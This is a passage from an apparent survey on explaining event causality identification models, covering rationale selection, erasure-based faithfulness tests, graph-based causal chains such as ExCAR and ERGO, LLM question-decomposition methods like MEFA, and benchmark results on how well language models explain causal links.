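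### Selecting the words first

A rationale model is designed to guarantee that the highlighted words were the ones used. A selector processes the whole text and picks out some words or sentences, called the *rationale*, and a predictor receives only those and gives the answer. For the example sentence, the selector might pick "died because flattened". The predictor can't have relied on "seven villages", because those words weren't in its input.

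The selector can learn from rationales that people have marked or from the yes/no labels alone. With labels alone, training rewards it for choosing words that lead the predictor to the right answer. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) tested both kinds in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales. In one dataset, which is close to causal prediction, the model reads a full report of a medical trial and decides whether a treatment increased, decreased or did not significantly change an outcome. A rationale model made from two BERT networks reached an F1 of 70.8 on this task. Its rationales overlapped with the human ones at an F1 of 46.8, so it often answered correctly from passages that people had not marked.

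DeYoung and colleagues regard such models as faithful by construction, provided that the selector and the predictor are independent. The guarantee covers only which words the predictor received, not why the selector chose them or how the predictor used them. The selector processes the whole text, so if the two parts are trained together, it could in principle determine the causal answer itself and pass on "because" as a signal for "yes".

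Selection by accuracy also fails when two pieces of text usually occur together. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, give the example of a beer review whose author dislikes the smell. Remarks about the taste predict the smell rating almost as well as remarks about the smell, because a reviewer who dislikes one tends to dislike the other. A selector may therefore pick the wrong remarks with little or no loss of accuracy. Their remedy favours words for which it is likely both that the label holds when the word is selected and that it would change without the word. In ECI, words for earthquakes and deaths also tend to occur together, so selecting for accuracy does little to single out the words that bear on the particular link.

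### Testing a highlight by erasing it

For methods without such a guarantee, DeYoung and colleagues use two erasure tests. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability the network assigns to its answer given the full text *x*, and let *r* be the highlighted words.

- comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*), the drop when the highlighted words are removed;
- sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*), the drop when only the highlighted words are kept.

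A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. In the invented example, highlighting "because" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 and a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25, so the cue word matters a lot but doesn't account for the whole prediction.

Some methods score every word without fixing how many to highlight. For these, DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the drops. The table gives the resulting comprehensiveness for four of their datasets, with random scores for comparison.

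| Task | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of treatments in trial reports | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Checking claims against a source | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

LIME did best on the last three tasks, and attention was only slightly better than random on two of them. On film reviews, attention's highlights were less faithful than LIME's but more plausible, meaning that they agreed better with the words people had marked. On the trial reports, the task closest to causal prediction, LIME and attention did barely better than random, if at all. The network predicted poorly on that task, with an F1 of 42.9, so there may have been little in its behaviour for any method to find.

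LIME also has an advantage in these tests because it gets its scores by deleting words, as the tests do. Deleting words can also produce abnormal English, such as "Ten people died seven villages were flattened", and a network trained on complete sentences may react to it unpredictably. If the probability drops, the reason may be that the missing word was important or only that the text is unlike the network's training data.

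Deleting words creates a further problem in ECI, because the question is about two of them. Once "flattening" is deleted from the earthquake sentence, it no longer makes sense to ask whether the flattening caused the killing, so a lower score for "yes" isn't evidence that the network had used the word's meaning. Replacing the word with another event, such as "frightening seven villages", would be a fairer test, but the result would depend on the replacement.

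Comparing attribution methods with one another can't replace testing them by changing the model's features. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie (2026) used attribution methods to score internal features of GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model, on a task of judging sentiment. The scores agreed fairly well across methods, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but they agreed poorly with the effects of switching the features off or strengthening them.

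### Highlights on causal sentences

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) applied six attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, to networks that detect causal language. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on texts about subjects such as climate change and traffic. Each input consisted of three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and the causal ones contained explicit markers such as "because" or "depend on". Both networks had an F1 above 98, so the methods should have had a clear signal to find.

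For BERT, LIME's top word was usually a causal verb, such as "produce" or "weaken". For ModernBERT, integrated gradients picked some causal verbs but also punctuation, words like "the", and topic words such as "climate" and "emissions". The highlights alone don't show whether this is a fault in the method or the network has learned that sentences about emissions tend to be causal. When the text was non-causal, the methods marked more punctuation and function words. A non-causal prediction often depends on the absence of causal words, which is hard to show by highlighting the words that are present.

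Another experiment by Kamp and colleagues shows that some of the pattern comes from the methods themselves. They trained the same networks on random strings, for instance of full stops and commas, with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. The plain gradient method still strongly favoured certain positions, such as the very start of the string. On one of these datasets, comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for every method and did not single out the plain gradient method.

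In *Event Causality Identification via Generation of Important Context Words*, Man, Nguyen and Nguyen (2022) trained a system, GenECI, to write the important words as part of its answer. GenECI fine-tunes T5, a network that turns one text into another. Given "Massive fires cause major damages in the downtown area", it should write "Yes, fires cause damages". The words after "yes" are the *dependency path*, the chain of grammatical links between the two events. A parsing program supplies this path for training. After ordinary training, a second round rewards the network for giving the right label, matching the path, and keeping its output similar in meaning to the input. GenECI's F1 on EventStoryLine was 58.8, compared with 55.4 without the path.

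The path GenECI writes doesn't explain the model's prediction, even though it looks like a rationale. GenECI writes the prediction before the path, so the words in the path can't have led to the prediction. Training also rewards the network for reproducing a parser's analysis of the grammar, regardless of what the network used to decide.

Two examples from Man and colleagues show that the grammatical path between two events may not reflect whether or how one caused the other. In one, an earthquake "killed 10 people and forced villagers to spend the night in tents", and GenECI correctly outputs "Yes, earthquake killed forced spend". The path includes "killed" because of how the sentence joins its verbs, though the deaths aren't why people slept in tents. In the other, a blackout caused by a quake ends and power returns. GenECI correctly finds no causal link between the quake and the return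 of power, but the path it gives with this "no" includes the word "caused".

*Advancing Event Causality Identification via Heuristic Semantic Dependency Inquiry Network* (2024) describes another ECI system, which uses the context to generate a word that could replace an event, then uses that word to judge the causal link. In a case where a murder led to questioning, it generated "investigated" in place of "questioned" and answered correctly. In a case that needed several steps of inference, it generated "retired" in place of "escorted" and answered incorrectly. Users can take an odd word like this as a warning that the system has misread the sentence, but they can't tell from a sensible word why it answered "yes".

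### When no word states the link

These methods work best when the text contains a word or phrase like "because". *Retrieval Augmented Generation based Large Language Models for Causality Mining* (2025) uses a prompt that tells an LLM that a phrase between the cause and the effect will help it see which is which, and asks it to find that phrase. But in the report on the Iranian earthquake, "flattening seven villages and killing 10 people", the only word linking the two events is "and". An LLM that followed the instructions would have to return "and" or make up a phrase.

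An attribution method would have the same problem, but it would be harder to notice because the method always produces scores. It would probably highlight "earthquake", "flattening" and "killing". These words name the events but not the link between them, which no method can highlight because readers supply it themselves and it isn't in the text.

Sometimes the text does name an intermediate event. The sentence from Cheng and colleagues about people trapped in collapsed buildings contains every event in the chain "earthquake → collapsed → trapped". A highlight could mark all three events but not the causal links between them, so the reader would have to work out that the collapse connects the other two. Even an explicit "because" shows only that the writer claims a link, without explaining how the flattening of a village causes deaths.

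For the Iranian sentence, a network that inferred how the people died could therefore produce the same highlights as one that outputs "yes" for any deadly earthquake, because both depend on the same three words. Deleting those words would lower both networks' confidence.

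## Supplying the steps between cause and effect

Some systems look up the steps that a text leaves out, such as walls falling on the villagers, and use them to make the prediction. The user can then read the prediction alongside a *causal chain*, a sequence of intermediate events leading from cause to effect. Other systems break the causal question into smaller ones and compute the answer from the replies.

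### ExCAR: a path from a graph of events

Du, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *ExCAR*, give the example of judging whether a fall in grain production raises inflation. The link is easier to see with two more events in between: grain prices get out of control, and food prices rise.

ExCAR takes two events, without any surrounding text, and returns a score for whether one caused the other, along with chains that connect them. It gets the chains from a causal event graph, a database in which each node is an event and each arrow means that one event causes another. Du and colleagues built an English graph from a sample of CausalBank, a collection of 314 million cause-and-effect pairs, and a Chinese one from web pages that they filtered by keyword. ExCAR then works as follows:

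1. It finds the three events in the graph that are most similar to the cause and the three most similar to the effect. Starting from the first group, it follows arrows for up to three steps to reach the second, and keeps at most eight intermediate events.
2. It turns each arrow into a rule, such as "food prices rise ⇒ inflation rises", and lists every chain of rules from cause to effect.
3. BERT converts the events in each chain into vectors. From these, ExCAR computes a strength between 0 and 1 for each rule, which depends on the earlier part of the chain. A fever is rarely life-threatening after a cold but often is after septicaemia, so "fever ⇒ danger to life" needs a different strength in each case.
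4. It multiplies the strengths of the rules to get the strength of the chain: *P*(*r*₁) × *P*(*r*₂ | *r*₁) × *P*(*r*₃ | *r*₁, *r*₂), and so on.
5. It combines the vectors of all the chains, giving stronger chains more weight, and converts the result into a score.

With invented strengths, the short chain from grain production through food prices to inflation might get 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and the longer one, which includes runaway grain prices, might get 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50. Both chains end with the rule that food prices raise inflation, but the rule is stronger in the longer chain because food prices are more likely to push up general inflation when grain prices are already out of control. ExCAR's real strengths for this rule were also higher in the longer chain.

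ExCAR learns the strengths of its rules from questions with known answers. Du and colleagues also train it to assign strengths near zero to false rules, such as real rules with cause and effect swapped.

ExCAR was tested on COPA, the two-choice test, and on C-COPA, a Chinese equivalent written for the study from news reports. ExCAR scores both options and picks the higher one, so it never has to judge whether a causal link exists at all. The table gives its accuracy and that of several simpler versions.

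| Version | COPA | C-COPA |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with the two events only | 73.4% | 74.5% |
| ExCAR, every strength fixed at 0.5 | 75.0% | 76.9% |
| ExCAR, graph flattened into one list of events | 75.4% | 77.1% |
| ExCAR, strengths that ignore earlier rules | 76.3% | 78.0% |
| Full ExCAR | 78.8% | 81.5% |

LLMs have since done far better on COPA, so ExCAR is now of interest mainly for its paths. Three experts rated how reasonable its strengths were for 200 Chinese questions, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.43, compared with 1.25 for the version that ignores earlier rules and 0.95 for fixed strengths. These ratings measure only plausibility, because an expert can judge whether food prices drive inflation but can't tell from the chain whether ExCAR's answer depended on it.

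### ERGO: letting pairs inform one another

ExCAR evaluates one pair of events at a time. A news report with 20 events contains 190 pairs, and the answer for one pair can be evidence about another. *ERGO* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2022) therefore makes each pair a node in a graph and connects two nodes if their pairs share an event, which gives each node in this example 36 neighbours.

ERGO takes a whole document with the events marked and returns a "yes" or "no" for every pair of events. It treats each pair as a node in a graph and gives it a vector made from the vectors of the two event words. It then updates each node's vector with an attention-weighted sum of its neighbours' vectors, and a classifier labels the pair from the updated vector. Chen and colleagues assume that causation is transitive, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. A confident "yes" for (A, B)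 and for (B, C) should therefore help the network find (A, C), even if those two events are paragraphs apart.

In a report on a shooting in Brooklyn, a gunman killed a mother, and police later arrested his half-brothers. ERGO linked the shooting to the killing, the killing to the arrest, and the shooting to the arrest, while BERT alone missed all three links.

On EventStoryLine, ERGO's F1 was 59.0 for events in the same sentence and 45.8 for events in different sentences, compared with 52.1 and 32.6 for BERT alone. The gain was larger across sentences, where the wording gives fewer clues. Replacing BERT with Longformer, which can process longer documents, raised ERGO's scores to 63.9 and 47.1. Connecting every pair of events to every other pair made the results worse, probably because errors spread between unrelated events.

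### Smaller questions for an LLM

LLM systems can build a path without a graph or labelled training data by asking several questions about each pair of events. *Dr.ECI* (2025) gives an LLM four roles. A Causal Explorer and a Mediator Detector look for unstated causes and for events that lie between the two. A Direct Reasoner and an Indirect Reasoner then use knowledge of causal structures to judge the pair. In Hao and colleagues' tests on EventStoryLine, *Dr.ECI* brought GPT-4o-mini's F1 to 46.1. Most of the gain came from higher recall, possibly because a model told to look for an intermediate event can nearly always produce one.

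Zeng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation*, ask different questions. Their system, MEFA, has an LLM estimate three things with probabilities: whether the first event came earlier (temporality), whether the second needed it (necessity), and whether it was enough to bring the second about (sufficiency). From the replies, MEFA computes

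- temporality = *P*(before) + *P*(simultaneous) − *P*(after)
- necessity = *P*(necessary) − *P*(no such relation)
- sufficiency = *P*(sufficient) − *P*(no such relation)

The LLM also rates how strongly the events depend on each other. If the two event words are in the same sentence, it lists any cue words. If they are in different sentences, it checks whether they refer to the same event, in which case neither can have caused the other. MEFA scores both causal directions and outputs the higher-scoring one if its score passes a threshold, or "none" otherwise.

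To combine the three main scores, MEFA uses a fuzzy Choquet integral, a kind of average in which weights belong to groups of evidence as well as to single pieces. Suppose the flattening of the Iranian villages gets 0.9 for temporality, 0.6 for necessity and 0.4 for sufficiency. Let temporality alone have a weight of 0.2, temporality with necessity 0.7, and all three together 1. The integral works up from the lowest score:

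0.4 × (1 − 0.7) + 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.2) + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.60

The 0.9 gets a low weight because happening first is weak evidence of being a cause. MEFA itself computes the weights from the number of pieces of evidence and the LLM's confidence, and adds a bonus when the pieces support each other.

Zeng and colleagues define a cause as an event that meets all three conditions, while Cheng and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, require only one of their three. MEFA relaxes the all-three requirement by averaging scores, so a low score for sufficiency lowers the total without ruling out a cause. Zeng and colleagues also tested a strict version that answers "yes" only if all the evidence agrees, so a single wrong reply is enough to make it miss a real cause. With DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese LLM, recall on EventStoryLine pairs in the same sentence was 48.4% for the strict version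 and 74.7% for MEFA.

With DeepSeek-V3, MEFA reached an F1 of 52.9 on those pairs, compared with 44.1 for a plain question, and raised precision from 36.6% to 47.1%. Its F1 was 40.8 when the direction also had to be right. ERGO still scores higher, but it needs training on labelled pairs, which MEFA does not.

*Event Causality Identification with Synthetic Control* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies a method from economics to stories. To estimate what terrorism cost the Basque Country, economists combined data from similar regions without terrorism into an artificial Basque Country and compared it with the real one. In one of the paper's stories, Denise goes for a walk to play Pokémon Go, steps into traffic and is nearly hit by a car. She then decides to play only on the sidewalk. To test whether the near miss caused her decision, the system looks for a "twin", someone with the same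 history who had no near miss, and checks whether the twin makes the same decision.

Such a twin rarely exists, so the system assembles one. It retrieves 100 short stories by keyword and uses GPT-3.5 to remove names, summarise the stories and reject those that contain the event in question. If fewer than two stories remain, it outputs "indeterminate". Otherwise, it keeps up to five, represents their beginnings as vectors and calculates weights so that the weighted sum is close to the vector for the beginning of Denise's story. It then applies the same weights to their endings, converts the resulting vector back into text and uses GPT-3.5 to check whether the original outcome occurs in that text. If it does, the system concludes that the near miss wasn't the cause.

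Wang and colleagues tested synthetic control on 70 stories in which GPT-4-turbo had wrongly named at least three of the four earlier events as causes. The method reached a precision of 26.6% and an F1 of 39.3, compared with 20.5% and 33.0 for GPT-4-turbo. This comparison favours synthetic control because Wang and colleagues chose stories that GPT-4-turbo had got wrong. COLA, an earlier method that also compares a story with imagined alternatives, had an F1 of 38.0. A newer method by Zhao, Li and colleagues, in *Mitigating Causal Bias in LLMs via Potential Outcomes Framework*, is also based on comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

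These systems differ greatly in cost. The numbers of LLM calls below assume one call per role, question or retrieved story.

| System | Input | Output | LLM calls per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExCAR | Two events and a causal event graph | Score, with chains and their strengths | None; BERT processes each chain |
| ERGO | Document with marked events | "Yes" or "no" for every pair | None; one trained network handles the document |
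| Dr.ECI | Text and two events | "Yes" or "no" | About 4 |
| MEFA | Text and two events | Cause, caused by, or none, with the replies | 5 |
| Synthetic control | Story as a sequence of events | "Yes", "no" or "indeterminate" | More than 100 |

For a report with 20 events, MEFA would need 950 calls. Zhao and colleagues add that splitting the question helps only if the LLM can answer the sub-questions, which smaller models may not be able to do.

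### Where paths break

A causal chain can lead to a false conclusion even if every step in it is true. In a well-known example from philosophy, a falling boulder causes a hiker to duck, and ducking causes him to survive. But the boulder did not cause his survival, because without it he would have been in no danger. A system that passes causality along the chain would tend to conclude that the boulder did cause it, and could display the two true steps in support.

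Denise's story is a milder case of the problem. Her love of the game led to the walk, which led her into the street, where she was nearly hit. GPT-4-turbo labeled all four earlier events as causes of her decision, which is correct if causation is transitive. The annotators accepted only the near miss as a cause. Someone who counts enabling conditions as causes could agree with GPT-4-turbo's answer.

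In practice, some links in the chain from cause to effect are wrong. If each of five links has a 0.9 probability of being right, and the errors are independent, the whole chain has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, of being right. The prediction can still be correct when a link is wrong, because the cause may have led to the effect by another route. A user who sees that the prediction is correct then has little reason to doubt the false explanation.

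It may be too optimistic to treat the links as independent, because links from different sources do not always fit together. *ReCo* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways this can happen. One is a *threshold effect*. Swimming in the sea makes people swallow salt water, and swallowing salt water causes dehydration, but a swimmer swallows far too little to become dehydrated. The other is *scene drift*. A video game leads to a dispute, and a dispute leads to a red card, but the dispute that leads to a red card happens in a football match.

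To see how often this happens, Xiong and colleagues retrieved chains of five events from a Chinese and an English causal graph. Annotators marked the first link at which each chain broke and which of the two problems caused the break. Of the 224 English chains in the test set, 164 still held at the third event and 105 at the fourth. The published scores imply that about 55 (25%) held to the end, as did about 19% of the 490 Chinese chains. If each of the four links were independently right 90% of the time, 66% of chains would hold. Some of the retrieved links may have been false already, but the comparison suggests that a path found by searching a graph is poor evidence of a causal link.

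ReCo is a network designed to detect such breaks. For each link, it estimates hidden conditions, such as how much salt water or what kind of dispute, and checks whether they are compatible with those of neighbouring links. It then predicts whether the chain is reliable and which problem it may have. Its accuracy was 71.8% on the English chains and 66.0% on the Chinese ones, compared with 69.8% and 62.6% for ExCAR. Calling every chain reliable would have scored about 66% and 60%, so neither system is good at detecting unreliable chains.

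Event graphs also have gaps. Zhao and colleagues point out that each new field needs its own causal knowledge, which takes a long time to collect and is never complete. When an event is missing from its graph, ExCAR starts from similar events. If the graph had nothing on flattened villages, ExCAR might start from flooded villages and return a chain about drowning. Retrieving more events also brings in irrelevant ones. On C-COPA, accuracy generally rose as the number of retrieved events went from zero to three, and fell once there were more than four.

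Even a complete graph would contain only the causal links that people write down. Wang and colleagues object that everyday writers use "because" loosely. For example, someone may write that a woman got a good job because she went to a top university, when the employer cared more about her ability. A graph built from such sentences would include the link between the university and the job, and a system could then use it to explain other people's careers.

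### Does the prediction depend on the path?

Du and colleagues call ExCAR interpretable because its rules "can provide insight to inference results". The rules can only do that if they affect the score, which ExCAR's design doesn't guarantee. BERT processes the cause, the intermediate events and the effect together, so the cause's vector can already contain information about the effect. The chain's vector starts as the cause's vector, and each rule adds to it in proportion to the rule's strength. If every strength were close to zero, the chain's vector would barely change, and the last layer could still compute a confident score from it.

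The displayed strengths are also a poor guide to how much each chain counted. ExCAR converts them into weights that add up to 1. Strengths of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, become weights of 0.69 and 0.31, so a chain with nine times the strength gets just over twice the weight. If ExCAR finds only one chain, that chain gets a weight of 1, however weak it is.

Some evidence suggests that the path matters. Fixing every strength at 0.5 lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on COPA and 4.6 on C-COPA, and BERT without any intermediate events did even worse. ExCAR also lost less accuracy than BERT when Du and colleagues deliberately disturbed the input. But these are average results for separate versions of the system. BERT answers nearly three quarters of the COPA questions correctly without a path, so ExCAR may not need one for those questions either, though it still displays one.

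A more direct test would keep the question and replace the intermediate events with those from another question. If the score for "inflation rises" stayed the same with a chain of events about a football match, the score would not have depended on the content of the original chain. A rationale model doesn't need this test, because its predictor receives only the selected words. ExCAR's predictor must also receive the cause and the effect, since the question is about them.

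ERGO has the same kind of bypass, because it builds each pair's vector from the text before any neighbouring pair contributes. It doesn't output a path either, so Chen and colleagues inferred one for the Brooklyn shooting from the attention weights, which are weak evidence of what a network used. The higher F1 shows that information from other pairs helps, but this information need not be causal. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of it comes from recognising two mentions of an arrest as the same event.

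Synthetic control does depend on its intermediate step, since the verdict comes from comparing the real outcome with the twin's. But Wang and colleagues admit that the twin's story, which they recover as text from the vectors, is sometimes incomprehensible to humans, though GPT-3.5 can work with it. In one example, the reconstructed ending has parents drinking coffee, a tired little mouse and a child who "felt better". GPT-3.5 matched this to a story whose narrator felt much better after finishing something. Wang and colleagues count this as a case where an LLM's tendency to fill in gaps is useful, but a user who wanted to know why the system had ruled out a cause would learn very little from the reconstructed text.

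MEFA has the best claim to being interpretable by design. A fixed formula turns the LLM's replies into the verdict, so anyone can change a reply and recalculate. Zeng and colleagues removed one question at a time and averaged the results over six LLMs. For EventStoryLine pairs in the same sentence, F1 for detecting a link was 44.8 with all the questions, 42.5 without the temporality question and 43.3 without the necessity question. Removing the sufficiency question raised F1 to 45.8, but the system then got the direction wrong more often. Removing the rating of how strongly the events depend on each other lowered F1 the most, to 39.1. Asking for that rating is close to asking the LLM whether the events are causally linked, so much of MEFA's success at detecting links seems to come from a vaguer version of the original question.

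The formula also doesn't show how the LLM arrived at each reply. A model that answers "yes" for any deadly earthquake could also reply that the flattening was necessary for the deaths. MEFA prompts the LLM to write explanations of its replies on temporality, necessity and sufficiency, but those explanations may not reflect what produced the replies.

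## Explaining the causal link in written language

An LLM can also explain the mechanism directly, without a graph or a set of sub-questions, when a user asks why a given cause led to a given effect.

Several studies have measured how well models recognise and explain causal links. In 2022, models were better at picking a cause than at explaining it. In 2023, they generated explanations that raters accepted almost as often as human-written ones, but they still predicted many causal links that weren't there.

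### Early models chose better than they explained

*e-CARE* (Du, Ding and colleagues, 2022) contains 21,324 two-choice questions, each with a written explanation. In one, Tom holds a copper block in his hand and heats it over a fire. The model has to choose between two effects: his fingers immediately feel burnt, or the block stays the same. The explanation is that copper is a good thermal conductor.

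Du and colleagues wanted explanations general enough to cover many cases. "Acid is corrosive", for example, explains both why rock dissolves in hydrochloric acid and why rust dissolves in sulphuric acid. They therefore started with general statements from an existing database. For each statement, annotators wrote a cause and an effect that it could explain, then added a wrong option. An algorithm replaced wrong options that were too easy to spot from their wording. After this step, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, chose correctly only 56% of the time when given the two options without the event they referred to.

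With the full question, GPT-2 chose the right cause or effect 69.5% of the time. For the explanation task, it received the correct cause and effect and had to explain why one led to the other. Three raters accepted 20.0% of 200 of its explanations, while volunteers accepted 89.5% of 200 of the human explanations.

Some of GPT-2's explanations were false or irrelevant. In one example, a man wanted to prevent cancer, and his doctor told him to eat more foods containing vitamin C. GPT-2 explained that vitamin C is an amino acid found in many foods. Vitamin C isn't an amino acid, and the explanation doesn't mention cancer.

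The gap between 69.5% on the two-choice questions and 20.0% on the explanations looks larger than it is, because guessing would score 50% on the questions and almost nothing on the explanations. A model that could answer 39% of the questions correctly and guessed the rest would also score 69.5%. The two results also come from separately trained copies of GPT-2, so they don't show that a single network recognised links it couldn't explain. A copy trained on both tasks did only slightly better at each.

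Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *WIKIWHY*, asked for the steps between cause and effect instead of a general principle. They searched Wikipedia for passages with phrases such as "because" and "resulted in". Paid workers turned these into 9,406 "why" questions and wrote explanations for the answers. One question is why rainfall is decreasing in the Tigris and Euphrates basin. The answer is climate change, and the explanation has to fill in how climate change reduces the rain. If *C* is the cause, *E* the effect and *S*₁ to *S*ₖ the sentences of the explanation, the requirement is

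*C* ∧ *S*₁ ∧ *S*₂ ∧ … ∧ *S*ₖ ⊢ *E*

The cause and the explanation together should imply the effect. Few everyday explanations meet this standard, and nearly two thirds of the human-written explanations in the dataset have only one step. The raters used a looser standard and asked whether an explanation was complete and satisfying.

Ho and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, with a few solved examples in the prompt. Three students rated its explanations for 50 entries in each setting.

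| What GPT-3 received | Explanations rated correct |
|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 66% |
| Effect only | 14% |
| Effect, and a cause found by a separate retrieval system | 38.7% |

With only 50 entries per setting, each figure could easily be off by ten percentage points, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. GPT-3 mostly failed in the second setting because it had to find the cause from memory. Assuming it explained equally well whenever it had the right cause, it found it for only about a fifth of the questions. The retrieval system, which looked up a Wikipedia passage and extracted an answer, would have found it for nearly three fifths.

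When GPT-3 was given both a cause and its effect and asked why A leads to B, its typical mistake was to rephrase "B because A". For the Iranian villages, that would be "the people died because their villages were destroyed", which is true but doesn't explain how the destruction killed them. The solved examples in the prompt didn't contain this mistake, so GPT-3 wasn't copying it from them. Ho and colleagues suggest that it may have memorised that A leads to B, but not why.

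GPT-2 and GPT-3 are long obsolete, and these results are now history. They remain useful mainly as a baseline for the change that followed.

### ChatGPT explained better than it judged

*Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* concludes that ChatGPT is "not a good causal reasoner, but a good causal explainer". The models first answered the e-CARE questions in their original two-choice form, then answered each as two yes/no questions, one for the right option and one for the wrong option. Finally, they explained the true causal links in the questions, and the researchers checked 100 explanations from each model. The table adds earlier results for GPT-2 and people.

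| | Two-choice questions | True links accepted | False links rejected | Explanations valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 69.5% | – | – | 20.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 76.7% | 41.0% | 86.4% | 83.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 79.1% | 75.5% | 66.9% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4 | 84.5% | 84.8% | 57.5% | 85.0% |
| People | 92.0% | – | – | 89.5% |

From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the score for choosing rose by 15 points and the score for explaining rose by 65. GPT-4 came close to the human score for explanations, but it also accepted 42.5% of the false links.

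The contrast was sharper on COPA, where GPT-4 scored 98.1% on the two-choice questions but rejected only 38.5% of the wrong options when each was posed as a separate yes/no question. Some of those "yes" answers are defensible, because COPA asks which option is more plausible, and the other may still be possible.

GPT-4 did worse still on pairs of events from news reports. On EventStoryLine, it recognised 94.7% of the causal pairs but only 41.4% of the non-causal ones. Its F1 was 42.2, compared with 45.6 for a BERT-based classifier trained on labelled pairs. On Causal-TimeBank, where causal pairs are much rarer, GPT-4 scored 11.5 and the BERT classifier 43.5.

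These figures also correct the GPT-4 accuracies calculated from Zhao and Yan's study of causal hallucination. The study's accuracy and hallucination rate match the 2023 evaluation, but its accuracy of 51.4% covers all pairs, most of which are non-causal. The calculation used 51.4% as the mean of GPT-4's accuracies on causal and non-causal pairs, which is actually 68%. It therefore gave 78% for causal pairs and 25% for non-causal pairs, each about 17 points too low.

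GPT-4 is good at explaining causal links but poor at judging whether they exist. Both results may reflect a tendency to assume that a link exists, which is a simpler explanation than two unrelated traits. This assumption does no harm when the model explains real links, but it causes errors on non-causal pairs in event causality identification (ECI).

The results for text-davinci-003, a predecessor of ChatGPT, support this reading. It answered "yes" far less often than GPT-4, but its explanations were about as good. It explained 83% of the true links correctly and identified only 41% of them as causal. If the 100 explanations are typical, at least 42% of the true links were ones the model could explain but didn't identify as causal when asked.

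Three solved examples in the prompt, one causal and two non-causal, were enough to remove the reluctance. With them, text-davinci-003 accepted 90.3% of the true links but rejected only 41.3% of the false ones. Its judgements depended heavily on the prompt. *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* also reports that they changed with the word used for "cause", and that asking for reasoning first tended to produce more false links.

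The explanation scores are also uncertain. With 100 explanations, a score of 85% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 77% to 91%, so the differences between the three newer models are too small to show which is best. The human score comes from the volunteers who rated the original dataset in 2022, and a different group may have been stricter or more lenient, so "close to human" is a rough comparison. The improvement over GPT-2 is much too large for either problem to explain.

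### Results from more models

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, tested 28 models on CaLM, a benchmark of 46 causal tasks. For the explanation task, they took 1,000 items from e-CARE and tried nine kinds of prompt with each model, in English and Chinese. Half of the combinations of model and prompt had an accuracy of 35.0% or less. The best combination, Claude 2 with a prompt that called it a helpful assistant for the task, reached 63.4%.

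The median is low partly because many of the models were small and some had no training in following instructions. It doesn't contradict the 82–85% for the GPT models, which answered a single prompt in English. But even the best combination in CaLM did worse than the GPT models, so the claim that LLMs explain causes almost as well as people rests on one small set of ratings.

CaLM also includes ECI, where GPT-4 had the highest average accuracy, 65.6%, and reached 67.0% with its best prompt. Claude 2, which led on explanations, had a similar best score on that task, but the two scores are not equivalent because random guessing would be expected to score 50% on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions and zero on explanations.

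One of the two most helpful prompts for explanations was a message that the model's first answer was wrong, followed by a request to try again. This probably worked because the accuracy of first answers was only 35%, so a new attempt could correct more answers than it could spoil.

The results by language are harder to trust. Models did better in English on almost 90% of CaLM's causal tasks, as one would expect from their training data, but on the explanation task 26 of the 28 models did better in Chinese. The 7B version of Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English text, scored 17.6 points higher in Chinese. The scoring probably favored Chinese explanations, since the model seems unlikely to reason better about causes in a language it was trained on much less. If so, some differences between models may also come from the scoring.

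All the models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier. In their 2026 survey, Zhao and colleagues still rely on the ChatGPT evaluation for the view that LLMs are relatively strong at explaining causal links, and the benchmarks they list for the task date from 2022 or earlier. Current models very likely write better explanations than GPT-4 did in 2023. Better explanations alone wouldn't show that they judge better, because GPT-4 had already improved much more at explaining than at judging.

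### Explaining links that do not exist

None of these explanation tasks tested whether a model would reject a false causal link. This omission is serious because someone who asks an LLM why one event caused another may be wrong that it did.

The effect-only setting in WikiWhy comes closest to such a test. GPT-3 often started from the wrong cause and then had to connect it to the effect. Raters marked only 14% of these explanations as correct, but found that 72% made logical sense and contained nothing untrue. So at least 58% were sensible but failed to explain the effect. Raters also found 90% of the explanations well written, so fluency did not help to identify the failures either.

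Something similar happens when models reason before answering a yes/no question. In Hao and colleagues' example of the man released on bail, each statement in the model's argument was reasonable. To disagree, a reader would have to question the whole idea that booking someone into jail causes his release.

Researchers could build a proper test from e-CARE, because every question comes with a wrong option. They could tell a model that Tom heated a copper block over a fire and the block stayed the same as a result, then ask why. A good answer would reject the causal link, while a poor one might explain that copper has a high melting point. That is true and sounds relevant, but it doesn't mean the fire caused the block to stay the same.

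A test of causal explanations should score a model on both true and false links. Suppose a hypothetical model correctly explains 85 of 100 true links but also invents explanations for 60 of 100 false ones. An analyst who asks about all 200 links will receive 145 explanations she might accept, and 60 of them (41%) will be for links that don't exist. The usual explanation score would count only the 85 correct explanations.

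### Why explanations are hard to score

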